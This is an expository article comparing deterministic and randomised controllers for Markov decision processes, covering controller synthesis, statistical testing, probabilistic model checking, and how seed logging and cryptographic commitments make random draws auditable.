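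In one example, an MDP starts by moving at random to one of four states, with probabilities 3/26, 5/26, 7/26 and 11/26. In each state the controller chooses goal 1 or goal 2, and it must reach each goal with probability ½ overall. A deterministic controller can do this only if some of the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 11 add up to 13, and none do. The closest it can get is 12/26 and 14/26, or about 46 and 54 per cent. Memory doesn't help, because the controller makes only one choice in each run. A randomised controller can meet the requirement by flipping a fair coin in every state.

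Four numbers are easy to check by hand, but 100 numbers have $2^{100}$ subsets, and no known method is fast in every case. Good approximations can still be feasible for large problems. Delgrange and colleagues used a commercial solver to compute good approximations of the trade-off curves for 13 test problems, some with tens of thousands of states. The MDPs they tested often had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic memoryless controllers.

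#### McMahan's approximation

McMahan accepts a slightly lower reward in exchange for a guaranteed running time. The method reverses the problem and looks for the lowest-cost deterministic controller that earns at least a given reward. It gives each state a "demand", the average reward the controller must still collect. At each step, the controller picks an action and sets a demand for every possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average new demand is at least the current demand. The algorithm rounds demands to a grid to limit their number, and works backwards from the last step.

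If any deterministic controller can keep within the budget, the algorithm finds one that does, with an expected reward at most $\varepsilon$ below the best. For $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, the running time grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

Halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 8, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128. The same method works for budgets that hold in every run or at every moment.

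The controller has to remember its current demand. With 10 steps, 10 states, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has about 22,000 values. The resulting controller is deterministic, but a person might find it much harder to read than the solution of the linear programme, which has no memory and randomises in at most one state.

McMahan's method can't handle several budgets at once or a limit on the probability of overspending. McMahan notes that even approximate solutions are provably hard to compute for these problems. A version of the method that guarantees a percentage of the best reward works only if rewards are never negative.

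#### Fixed memory and poor sensors

For a POMDP controller with a fixed number of memory states, the deterministic problem is NP-complete and the randomised one is ETR-complete. ETR, the existential theory of the reals, covers questions such as whether any real numbers satisfy both $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ and $xy > 0.4$. Andriushchenko and colleagues place ETR between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

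The equations for reaching a target are polynomial because states that look alike must share the same action probabilities. An unknown probability of choosing an action is then multiplied by an unknown probability of success from the next state. The best action probabilities may be irrational. If the corridor robot started at the left end two times in three, it would do best to choose "right" with probability $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.586.

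A deterministic controller has finitely many possible tables, and a computer can check any one of them by solving linear equations. But the number of tables grows very quickly with memory. With 4 actions and 6 observations, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ controllers without memory. With two memory states, the table has 12 entries, and each entry specifies one of 8 combinations of action and next memory state, which gives $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, controllers.

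### What synthesis programs find

Programs that build controllers automatically rule out many tables at once instead of checking each one. Andriushchenko and colleagues group the candidates into large families and calculate how well a controller could perform if it could switch between members of a family at every step. This calculation is easy because it only involves a fully observed MDP. If the resulting performance is worse than that of the best controller found so far, the program discards the whole family. Otherwise, it splits the family and repeats the process.

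The 2023 paper that criticised randomised policies for limiting predictability gives an example with about 20 billion candidate controllers. Its program found the best controller with three memory states after 105 queries, then used another 440 to prove that no other controller of that size is better.

Their new method combined this search through tables with one that tracks a probability for each possible state, and each search used the controllers that the other had found. The combination improved performance by up to 40 per cent over either search alone. It also found controllers up to about a hundred times smaller that performed only slightly worse. In one artificial problem, the aim was to reach a target in as few steps as possible. The controller found by tracking probabilities took 18,870 steps on average, and the one found by searching through tables took 8,223. The combined method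 found the best possible controller, which took 4,805.

These results show that small deterministic controllers can be good, but not how much performance is lost by ruling out randomness, because the researchers didn't compare them with the best randomised controllers. Andriushchenko and colleagues came closer to that comparison in 2022, when they tested a deterministic search on a small grid problem. The controller had to reach a target with a required probability while minimising a cost. The method of Winterer and colleagues, which allows some memory and limited randomisation, had reached a cost of 3.43 in 2.8 seconds. The deterministic search matched this within a second by adding one memory state, and reached 3.29 in 389 seconds after adding nine. Memory did replace randomness there, but this is one small problem, and a method with unrestricted randomisation might have done better. On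 two larger problems, the deterministic search failed to find a good controller.

Hudák and colleagues handle large problems differently, by first training a neural network with memory to control a simulated machine. A second program uses the network's observed behaviour to build a finite-state controller that imitates the network. They then compute the controller's exact performance from the induced Markov chain, which they can't do for the network. On problems with many states, this method did better than the leading programs that work directly from the model.

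The extracted controllers are randomised, both in their actions and in how they update their memory. Their finite memory makes the exact calculation possible, so a designer doesn't have to give up randomness to get it. Making such a controller deterministic by always taking its most probable action isn't safe. In the corridor, a controller that went right 51 per cent of the time would become one that always goes right, which fails half the time.

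### Switching off the noise after training

Rounding is less dangerous when actions are quantities, such as a steering angle, and the randomness is a small disturbance around a sensible value. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) train controllers with random noise so that the controllers try out alternatives, then remove the noise before deployment. They add the noise either to each action or to the controller's internal settings once at the start of each run.

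They give a limit on how much the change can matter. Let $J_{\text{noisy}}$ be the expected cost during training and $J_{\text{det}}$ the expected cost with the same settings but no noise. Then

$$|J_{\text{det}} - J_{\text{noisy}}| \leq L\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of quantities it disturbs, and $L$ limits how fast the expected cost can change as those quantities change. With $L = 2$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $d = 4$, the expected cost changes by at most 0.2. Halving the noise halves the limit. The same bound applies to every cost with a budget, so a designer can leave a margin of that size during training.

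Training without added noise is possible but can be slow. Montenegro and colleagues cite one such method, which relies on randomness in the environment for variety. The number of samples in its guarantee grows as $\varepsilon^{-18}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that number by 262,144. Randomness during training can therefore be useful even if the designer wants none in the finished controller.

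The limit on the change is useful only if a small change in an action has a small effect. A car that can pass an obstacle on either side breaks this condition, because the average of a left turn and a right turn steers it into the obstacle. The proof that the method finds the best deterministic controller also depends on a stronger assumption, which implies that mixing deterministic controllers of the kind being trained would bring no gain. The delivery robot violates that assumption because it gains by mixing its two routes.

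## How much more testing and verification randomness demands

If the finished controller still makes random draws, testers may have to run it more often. They need many more runs to find a rare fault in one particular scenario or to compare two versions of the controller, but no extra runs to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. With a reliable model, they can calculate the failure probability instead of measuring it, though randomness can make the calculation much larger.

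### Scenarios the tester chooses

Because a scenario fixes the environment's chance events, a deterministic controller fails in a given scenario either always or never, and one run is enough to find out which. Suppose a randomised controller fails in that scenario with probability $q$ on each run. The probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ runs is $1 - (1-q)^n$, the same formula as for the spammer who keeps trying. To make this probability at least $c$, the tester needs

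$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

A tester needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 runs, and 2,995 runs for a fault that occurs once in 1,000.

How long 2,995 runs take depends on the simulator. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave several testing programs 12 hours each on the same hardware. The simplest program, which picks scenarios at random, averaged 444,764 runs with a simulated walking robot but only 2,377 in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. At the CARLA rate, 2,995 runs of one driving scenario would take about 15 hours.

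The number of runs multiplies when testers want to cover many scenarios. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, mapped the failures of a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fixed the simulator's random draws and tried about 4 million evenly spaced values of the initial force on the craft, one run for each. The failures, about 0.5 per cent of the total, were unevenly spread. For a randomised controller, a map equally good at revealing one-in-a-thousand faults would take about 3,000 runs for each value, or 12 billion in total.

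Counting sequences of actions gives even larger numbers, but these can overstate how much testing is needed. A controller that makes 20 two-way draws can produce $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ sequences in a single scenario. If all are equally likely, a tester who simply reran the scenario would need about 15 million runs, on average, to see every one. But many sequences may have the same result. A robot that steps left or right 20 times along a line can finish in only 21 places, so a tester who cares only where it finishes has far fewer cases to consider.

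Simplifying a failing test also takes more runs when the controller is random. Groce and Holmes propose running each shortened test in several small batches and keeping it only if it fails often enough in every batch. Suppose a program should keep only tests that fail at least 30 per cent of the time. A shortened test that really fails 10 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of failing three or more times in a batch of 10 runs, so a program that ran one batch for each of 1,000 such tests would wrongly keep about 70. Requiring a test to reach that threshold in ten batches in a row practically eliminates these mistakes, but every test the program keeps then needs 100 runs, compared with one for a deterministic controller in a fixed scenario.

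### Scenarios sampled from expected use

Testers often care less about any one scenario than about how often the controller will fail in use. They can estimate this by sampling a new scenario for every run, with each kind of scenario as common as it will be in practice. Let $\theta(s)$ be the probability that the controller fails in scenario $s$. This is always 0 or 1 for a deterministic controller, and can be anything in between for a randomised one. Either way, a run in a freshly sampled scenario fails with probability

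$$p = \sum_s \Pr(s)\,\theta(s).$$

The runs are independent, so if the controller fails each run with probability $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. If the testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any $p$ that would make this probability less than 0.05. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, the highest failure rate they can't rule out is about $3/n$. After 3,000 runs without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the controller's failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000.

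The calculation uses only the average $p$, not the individual values of $\theta(s)$, so determinism does not reduce the number of tests needed. The result is the same whether the controller always fails in one scenario in 1,000 or fails once in 1,000 runs of every scenario.

Some recent methods for certifying controllers use the same reasoning. *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for building controllers with formal guarantees, relies on a theorem about a random input $X$ and a function $f$ that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the sampling procedure finds no failure, then with confidence at least $1-\delta$ the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem also applies to a randomised controller if $X$ includes the controller's random draws.

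*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to do something similar for average scores between 0 and 1. The inequality implies that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 10,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.012. The runs must be independent, but the controller can be deterministic or randomised. The paper also fixes the controller before drawing the test runs. This matters for both kinds of controller, because if engineers adjust a controller until it passes a set of tests, those tests no longer give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate.

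#### Where the variation comes from

Let $Y$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S$ be the sampled scenario. The variance of $Y$ has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta(S))}_{\text{between scenarios}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}[\theta(S)(1-\theta(S))]}_{\text{within scenarios}}.$$

The first part measures how much the failure probability differs from one scenario to another. The second measures how much the result varies when testers rerun the same scenario. Three controllers that each fail in 10 per cent of runs divide the same total differently:

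| How the controller fails | Between scenarios | Within scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, in 10% of scenarios | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Half the time, in 20% of scenarios | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10% of the time, in every scenario | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Making a controller deterministic without changing its failure rate moves all the variance into the first column but doesn't reduce the total.

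The split does affect how testers should divide their budget between new scenarios and reruns. If they sample $m$ scenarios and run each $k$ times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is $B/m + W/(mk)$, where $B$ and $W$ are the between-scenario and within-scenario parts. Reruns add nothing for a deterministic controller, because $W = 0$. They reduce the variance for a randomised one, but the same number of runs in new scenarios would reduce it at least as much, so reruns are worthwhile only when scenarios are expensive to set up. If setting one up on a test track costs 20 times as much as a run, the cheapest way to reach a given variance for the controller in the table's middle row is to run each scenario five times.

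### Comparing two versions

After changing a controller, engineers usually run it on a fixed set of scenarios to check that they haven't broken anything, which is called regression testing. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and a randomised controller passes each independently with probability 0.9. Its score averages 90, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$, so the same controller could easily score 93 on one run and 87 on the next. A deterministic controller's score on those scenarios changes only if someone changes the controller.

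If the pass rate of the old version is $p_1$ and that of the new one is $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each version is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The first constant limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the second gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop. Detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.85 takes 538 runs of each version, so engineers would have to run the 100 scenarios more than five times on each. Detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.89 takes about 11,600 runs of each version. With a deterministic controller, one pass through the 100 scenarios would reveal even a single new failure among them.

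Testers can save runs by checking the evidence after each one. In a sequential probability ratio test, each result changes the odds between two hypotheses, and the test stops when the odds are high or low enough. If the old pass rate is known to be 0.9 and the engineers fear a drop to 0.85, each failure multiplies the odds of a drop by $0.15/0.10 = 1.5$ and each pass multiplies them by $0.85/0.90$, or about 0.94. With the error limits above, this test takes about 160 runs on average to detect a real drop to 0.85, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs takes about 250. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the sequential test to AI agents.

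#### What an exact comparison leaves open

The deterministic comparison is exact only for the scenarios in the set, and retraining a controller can introduce failures in others. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot's controller on failures that a testing program had found, then tried it on 1,000 separate, randomly chosen configurations. With failures from one program, MDPFuzz, the failure rate fell from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent, but 0.9 per cent of configurations had new failures. The retraining had therefore removed about 12 failures and added about 9.

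If every configuration gives the same result each time, engineers can list all 21 changes and investigate them. They still can't conclude that the new version is better in general, because retraining that was equally likely to help or harm in each case would do at least this well about one time in three.

If the controller had failed at random in 1.6 per cent of runs in every configuration, the list would have been useless, because two sets of runs with an unchanged controller would produce about 16 apparent new failures and about as many apparent repairs.

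#### Using the same random numbers

One way to reduce the noise is to give both versions the same random numbers. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of failures of the two versions, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

The covariance is zero when the two versions use separate random numbers. If they share random numbers, both tend to be lucky or unlucky in the same scenarios, so the covariance is positive and the difference varies less.

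Suppose each run uses one random number between 0 and 1. The old version fails if the number is below 0.10, and the new one fails if it is below 0.08. Over 100 scenarios, the new version has two fewer failures on average. If each version draws its own numbers, the standard deviation of that difference is 4.0, so the improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. If both versions use the same number in each scenario, their results differ only when it lies between 0.08 and 0.10, and the standard deviation falls to 1.4. Two identical versions tested this way would always have the same number of failures.

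Sharing random numbers between the two versions works less well in long runs. If the new version makes one extra draw early on, every later number serves a different purpose in the two runs. Engineers can avoid that by assigning a number to each purpose and time step in advance. But once the two versions have taken different actions, they face different situations, and sharing numbers may no longer help much.

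Testers can also reuse the environment's random numbers across controllers. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a starting state plus a key that determines all the simulator's random draws, so every controller faces the same draws. They also make randomised controllers deterministic by always taking the most likely action. That removes the noise, but the controller tested is then different from the one the builder may intend to use.

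### Tests that fail by chance

Experience with ordinary software suggests that developers often respond to noisy tests by weakening them. Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, searched 345 projects that rely on probabilistic or machine-learning software and found 75 cases in which developers had dealt with a flaky test. Randomness in the algorithm itself caused the flakiness in 45 of them. Developers most often loosened the threshold for passing, which they did in 15 cases. In 10 cases they removed or disabled the test, and in another 10 they marked it as flaky so that it would rerun after a failure.

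One of these tests trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and required an average score above 20. The controller sometimes took a random action to explore, so its score varied and the test occasionally failed. Most of the 45 cases, including this one, involved randomness during training, so they show how varying results affect a set of tests, but not how often a finished randomised controller causes that variation.

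Dutta and colleagues also built a tool that reruns a test until the measured values settle into a stable distribution. It needed about 45 runs per check on average, far fewer than 2,995, because it uses the measured values and not just whether the test passed. If a car must stay at least one metre from the kerb, 45 measured distances show whether it usually has plenty of room or nearly none. This approach works when failure is the extreme end of ordinary variation. It can miss a rare random action that sends the car across the pavement, because the other measurements would show no sign of it.

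Reading the code doesn't yet look like a substitute for rerunning the tests. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) found that large language models are poor at identifying flaky tests from their code alone. Reruns can also mislead if they aren't independent. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) ran sets of tests 10,000 times and found that 75 per cent of flaky tests failed in clusters, which averaged 13.5 tests. A slow network, for instance, can make many tests fail together. A controller's random draws should be independent from run to run, so the sample-size formulas suit deliberate randomness better than they suit such accidental faults.

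*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that language-model agents cause a similar problem, since the same test can pass in one run and fail in the next.

### Tools built for deterministic controllers

Many programs for testing learned controllers are fuzzers, which generate large numbers of starting situations and alter the promising ones in search of failures. Mazouni and colleagues explain that MDPFuzz, one of the best known, is for deterministic controllers. It concentrates on situations in which a slight change greatly affects the reward, because a controller that sensitive may be close to failing. With a randomised controller, the reward can change by chance alone, so MDPFuzz would waste time on situations that aren't sensitive.

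Randomness in the environment causes the same problem. Mazouni and colleagues found that two of the original tests of MDPFuzz used simulators with uncontrolled random draws, which could make the results unstable and prevented exact repeats. They fixed the draws for the walking robot but couldn't do so completely in CARLA, where other vehicles choose at random which way to turn at junctions.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, show what it takes to adapt such a tool. Their program, Delta, looks for situations in which a controller performs worse than it could. It trains a second controller, the challenger, on records of the first one's tests, then starts both from the same situation and reports a fault if the challenger earns more reward. Delta assumes that the controllers and the environment are deterministic, so one run of each controller is enough to compare them.

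To test controllers in random gusts of wind, He and colleagues run both the controller under test and a challenger five times from every starting situation, then apply a statistical test. Pairing every run of one with every run of the other gives 25 comparisons, and the challenger must win at least 21 for the result to count as a fault. In two hours, Delta found about 88 faults in a hopping robot's controller with wind, compared with about 1,739 in a similar experiment without it. The number fell partly because of the extra runs and partly because the definition of a fault was stricter, since without wind even a tiny difference in reward counts. The two experiments also used different controllers, so the ratio doesn't show how much harder randomness makes testing.

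Five runs don't remove all the noise. If the two controllers were equally good everywhere, the test would still report a fault in about 1 starting situation in 21, or about 48 false alarms in 1,000 situations. The randomness came from the wind, so the testers would have faced the same problem with a deterministic controller.

These tools give deterministic controllers a practical advantage that the sample-size formulas leave out. The advantage shrinks when the tools do little better than random sampling, which works equally well for both kinds of controller. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, MDPFuzz found 5,861 distinct crashes on the simplest task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and random testing found 5,731. MDPFuzz found 11,945 on the walking robot, compared with 8,026 for random testing, and 291 in the driving simulator, compared with 157. Guided search therefore seems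 to matter most for complicated tasks, where each run is also slowest.

### Calculating instead of running

Probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error because it analyses the induced Markov chain, which combines the controller's probabilities with the environment's. *COOL-MC* (2026), which checks learned controllers for bridge maintenance, notes that this chain fully describes a controller's observable behaviour, including the probability of every outcome. A rare fault that would take thousands of runs to find appears in the chain as a small probability. The result is only as accurate as the model of the environment. The model checker Storm, described in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), also accepts models that give a range for each probability instead of an exact value.

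In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) measured how much randomness adds to the work of verification. Their program begins at the starting state and gets the probability of each action from the controller, a neural network. It keeps every action with a probability above zero, adds all the states those actions could lead to, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. It then multiplies the controller's probabilities by the environment's. If the controller chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that adds 0.06 to the probability of moving there. The model checker Storm does the final calculation.

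The method works for networks of any size, because the program uses only the network's outputs. But the controller must have no memory, and the states and actions must be discrete.

Gross and Spieker trained controllers for three tasks. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They checked each controller as it was, then checked a deterministic version that always took the likeliest action:

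| Probability calculated | States, likeliest action | Seconds | Result | States, all actions | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses safely | 123 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 496 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Freeway: turns back after setting out | 21 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 272 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 146 | 0.0 | 40,960 | 1,313 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 625 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 15,625 | 1,325 | 0.84 |

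In Avoidance, randomness multiplied the number of states by 25 and the time by almost 900. There are two reasons not to generalise from these increases.

First, Gross and Spieker checked each environment without a controller, choosing whichever actions made the event most likely. For Avoidance, this model had the same 15,625 states and even more transitions, but it took only 2.0 seconds. Nearly all of the 1,325 seconds therefore went on querying the network and building the chain, and Gross and Spieker suggest that a better way of building the model could speed this up.

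The other concerns the 625 states, which suggest that the deterministic agent never moved. On a 5-by-5 grid, two obstacles can be in $25^2 = 625$ arrangements, while an agent and two obstacles can be in $25^3 = 15{,}625$. The deterministic agent's chain also has 8,698 transitions, exactly the number one would get if the agent stayed in a corner while each obstacle moved one cell in a random direction or stayed put when it hit a wall. A deterministic agent that moved around the grid would have reached more states, so the 25-fold saving probably comes more from this agent staying still than from determinism in general.

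In all four checks, the randomised controller could reach every state in the environment. This is common with neural networks, which usually give every action a probability above zero. A memoryless controller can't reach more states than the environment has, so the size of the environment limits how much verification work randomness can add. Randomness matters most when the whole environment is too large to model but a deterministic controller would visit only a small part of it.

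#### Why tiny probabilities matter

The Crazy Climber result is more worrying than the running times. The actual controller is certain to collide eventually, but a deterministic version that always takes the most likely action never does. An auditor who checked only the deterministic version would have found a collision probability of 0.0 and wrongly approved the actual controller. The builder could have relied on that result by deploying the deterministic version instead.

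Whether a controller meets a requirement that something must never happen depends on which actions it can take, not on how likely it is to take them. If one possible action leads to a collision, the controller breaks the requirement whether it takes that action half the time or once in a billion steps. If there is no time limit, a small risk can become a certainty. If the controller has at least probability $\rho > 0$ of colliding in the next $k$ steps, whatever has happened so far, then the probability that it avoids a collision for $m$ consecutive periods of $k$ steps is at most $(1-\rho)^m$, which tends to zero as $m$ grows.

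A result of 1.0 therefore does not show how soon the collision will come. A controller with a one-in-a-million chance of colliding at each step will certainly collide eventually, but the chance that it does so in the first 1,000 steps is only 0.1 per cent. For a machine with a limited working life, a property with a time limit, like the 100 steps in Avoidance, is more useful. A designer who needs collisions never to happen has to set the probability of every dangerous action to exactly zero.

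Since only the possible actions matter for such requirements, testers can also ignore the probabilities and search for the worst case. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) do this for controllers that choose one action per state in an environment with uncertain outcomes. Their program searches for a run that ends in an unsafe state, favouring outcomes that bring the machine closer to one. This found many more unsafe runs than picking outcomes at random. The program then works backwards to find the decision after which the machine could no longer guarantee safety. Accelerating a car towards a wall is such a decision, but there is none to find when the car is hit by an object it could not have avoided. A tester could apply the method to a randomised controller by treating each action the controller might draw as another uncertain outcome.

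#### Later work and the cost of memory

Researchers have since extended model checking to new kinds of controller, but often only to deterministic ones. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a controller as a rule that gives one action per state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) builds its chains by querying the controller for a single action in every reachable state. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does cover randomised controllers, and sums over their actions as Gross and Spieker do. Four measurements on three small games are still weak evidence of how much randomness would add to the work of verifying a large system.

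An auditor can sometimes avoid this extra work. *Weight-Space Programming* uses as a reference the highest and lowest probabilities that any controller could achieve in an environment. If even the highest possible probability of a collision is acceptable, every controller passes, randomised or not, and the auditor doesn't need to examine the network.

Replacing randomness with memory can also make verification harder, because the induced chain must include the memory state as well as the world state. In the earlier example of McMahan's method, with 10 world states and about 22,000 values for the remembered demand, the chain has up to about 220,000 pairs of world state and remembered demand at each time step. The chain for the memoryless randomised controller from the linear programme has only the 10 world states.

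## Whether recording or fixing the random draws makes a controller auditable

Most randomised controllers use a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Let $u_t$ be the generator's number at step $t$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A robot that should go right half the time goes right when $u_t < 0.5$ and left otherwise. The seed determines every $u_t$, so the robot's actions depend only on the seed and its observations, and anyone who has both can work out exactly what it did.

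An engineer who has the right seed can repeat one of the coin-tossing robot's rare long runs at the first attempt, which weakens the argument that chance failures are hard to reproduce. *How to develop randomized programs* (Coleman, 2020) compares a randomised program to a bag of deterministic programs, and choosing a seed to picking one of them. Choosing a seed is much like drawing a complete plan at the start of a run instead of drawing an action at every step. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the bag holds up to that many deterministic controllers.

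### What to record

The seed alone is not enough to repeat a run, and programs often don't keep even that. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article on how outsiders can check automated decisions, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out that programmers have long used the time of day as a seed. Nobody can reproduce the output unless the program treats that time as one of its inputs. The log should identify the generator and its version as well as the seed, because different generators turn the same seed into different sequences. A new version of a shared library can also change what a program does.

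The order of the draws also matters. Suppose a delivery robot uses one generator both to choose its route and to pick camera images for checking. If it picks one extra image, that draw uses up the number meant for the route, and the robot may take a different road. Coleman says such bugs are nearly impossible to track down, and recommends giving each component its own generator with an independently chosen seed.

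The log must also include everything the controller observed. Even a complete log may not be enough to reproduce the controller's decisions on some hardware, where the same calculation can give slightly different results.

Designers can also store the random numbers. A robot that draws ten numbers a second for 24 hours uses 864,000 of them, which take up about 7 megabytes. If the log includes the probability of each action, an auditor can check every choice by comparing two numbers, without running the generator. Evaluators need the same probabilities for inverse-propensity weighting. But the numbers could be made up, so the auditor still needs the seed to confirm that the generator produced them. Kroll and colleagues note that intruders often rewrite logs to hide an attack, which is why operators restrict access to sensitive logs or send them to a separate system.

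### Seeds that nobody tested

A replay shows what the controller did with one seed. Coleman warns of bugs that appear only with certain seeds, and cites Aleksey Bilogur, who analysed public code on GitHub and found that 75 per cent of seeds were 0, 1 or 42. Testers who used only those seeds would examine three of the 4.3 billion possible controllers.

Choosing seeds at random is better, but the earlier sample-size formula still applies. If 3,000 random seeds produce no failure in one scenario, up to about one seed in 1,000 could still cause a failure there, which is 4.3 million seeds in all. Recording seeds makes it much easier to study a failure that someone has already found, but it doesn't help them find one.

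A builder could avoid this problem by choosing one seed, testing the controller with it and restarting the generator from that seed at the start of every run, which makes the controller deterministic. Half of all seeds begin with two different tosses, and in the corridor with reliable moves any of these makes the robot exactly as good as the alternating controller or its mirror image. About one seed in 512 begins with ten identical tosses, and the robot would then take more than ten steps every time it started from one particular end. Two test runs, one from each end, are enough to tell a good seed from a bad one.

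Restarting the generator from the same point on each run works in the corridor because nobody is trying to outwit the robot. If a security guard's rota came from a generator that restarted every Monday, the guard would follow the same rota each week, and a burglar could learn it. If the generator instead continues from one run to the next, each run uses a part of the sequence that testers may never have tried.

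### Seeds that somebody chose

An operator who can choose the seed can choose the result. Kroll and colleagues observe that any outcome a random process could have produced is consistent with its rules, however unlikely it was. Suppose an official runs a lottery in which a friend has a 1 per cent chance of winning. The official can rerun the program with new seeds until the friend wins, then publish the last seed. This takes 100 attempts on average, which would take many hours with numbered balls but only moments on a computer. An auditor who replays the draw will get the published result.

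Builders can do the same with tests before deployment. Suppose a controller fails in 5 per cent of runs, and an auditor asks for the seeds and logs of 100 runs without a failure. The chance that 100 runs all succeed is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, so a builder would need to try about 170 sets of 100 seeds on average. At the speed of the simulated walking robot that Kang and colleagues tested, this would take less than half an hour. The submitted log would be complete, and every run in it would replay correctly. A builder with a deterministic controller could cheat in the same way by choosing the seeds for the environment, so the auditor should supply the seeds in both cases.

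A draw is fair only if the operator can neither control nor predict it, because knowing the result in advance is as useful to a cheat as choosing it. Kroll and colleagues cite the case of an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association in the United States who installed software on the computer that controlled the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

### Committing to a seed in advance

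An operator can use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, to prove that it did not choose a convenient seed. The operator combines a secret number $R$ with a long random key $k$ and publishes $C = H(R, k)$, where $H$ is a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody can work out $R$ from $C$, and the operator can't later find a different number and key that give the same $C$. To open the commitment, the operator publishes $R$ and $k$, and anyone can check that they produce $C$.

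The computer scientist Edward Felten, one of Kroll's co-authors, applied this to random searches at an airport. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) quotes Felten's procedure, which goes like this:

1. Before the checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret number $R$ and publish a commitment to it.
2. They then roll dice in public to produce a second number, $S$.
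3. They add the two numbers to get the day's key, $K = R + S$.
4. When a traveller gives the name $N$, a fixed public function of $K$ and $N$ determines whether officials search that person.
5. At the end of the day officials open the commitment. Every traveller can now compute $K$ and check the decision about them.

Each number makes up for a weakness of the other. If the key were only the dice roll, a smuggler could watch the dice and calculate whose bags officials would search. If it were only $R$, officials could pick a value that spared their friends. Suppose both numbers run from 0 to $M-1$ and the sum wraps round like the hours on a clock. For any $R$ the officials commit to,

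$$\Pr(K = k) = \Pr(S = k - R) = \frac{1}{M},$$

so fair dice make every key equally likely. The order is essential. If officials could see the dice before choosing $R$, they could produce any key they liked.

$R$ also has to have many possible values. If it had only a million and officials searched 5 per cent of travellers, each name and result that a bystander overheard would reveal up to 0.29 bits about $R$. After about 70 of these, the bystander might be able to identify $R$ and predict the rest of the day's searches.

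The same method would suit the guard who protects site A with probability 0.6. Each month, the guard's employer could commit to a number and combine it with a public dice roll to produce a key. After the month ended, an auditor could check that the guard's position each night followed from the key and not from the guard's own preference. Revealing the key then would not help the burglar, because the next month would have a new one.

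#### Ways round the commitment

Kroll and colleagues describe several ways to cheat that a careful design has to block. An operator who knows the sequence of draws can rearrange the applicants so that a favourite gets a favourable draw. Felten's procedure prevents this because each result depends on the traveller's name, not their place in the queue. An operator may also refuse to open the commitment. Everyone can then see that something is wrong, but not what it is. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the refusal and assume the worst about the missing contents. An operator who dislikes the key can also pretend that a computer has failed and ask for a fresh roll, so the rules should require every restart to be public.

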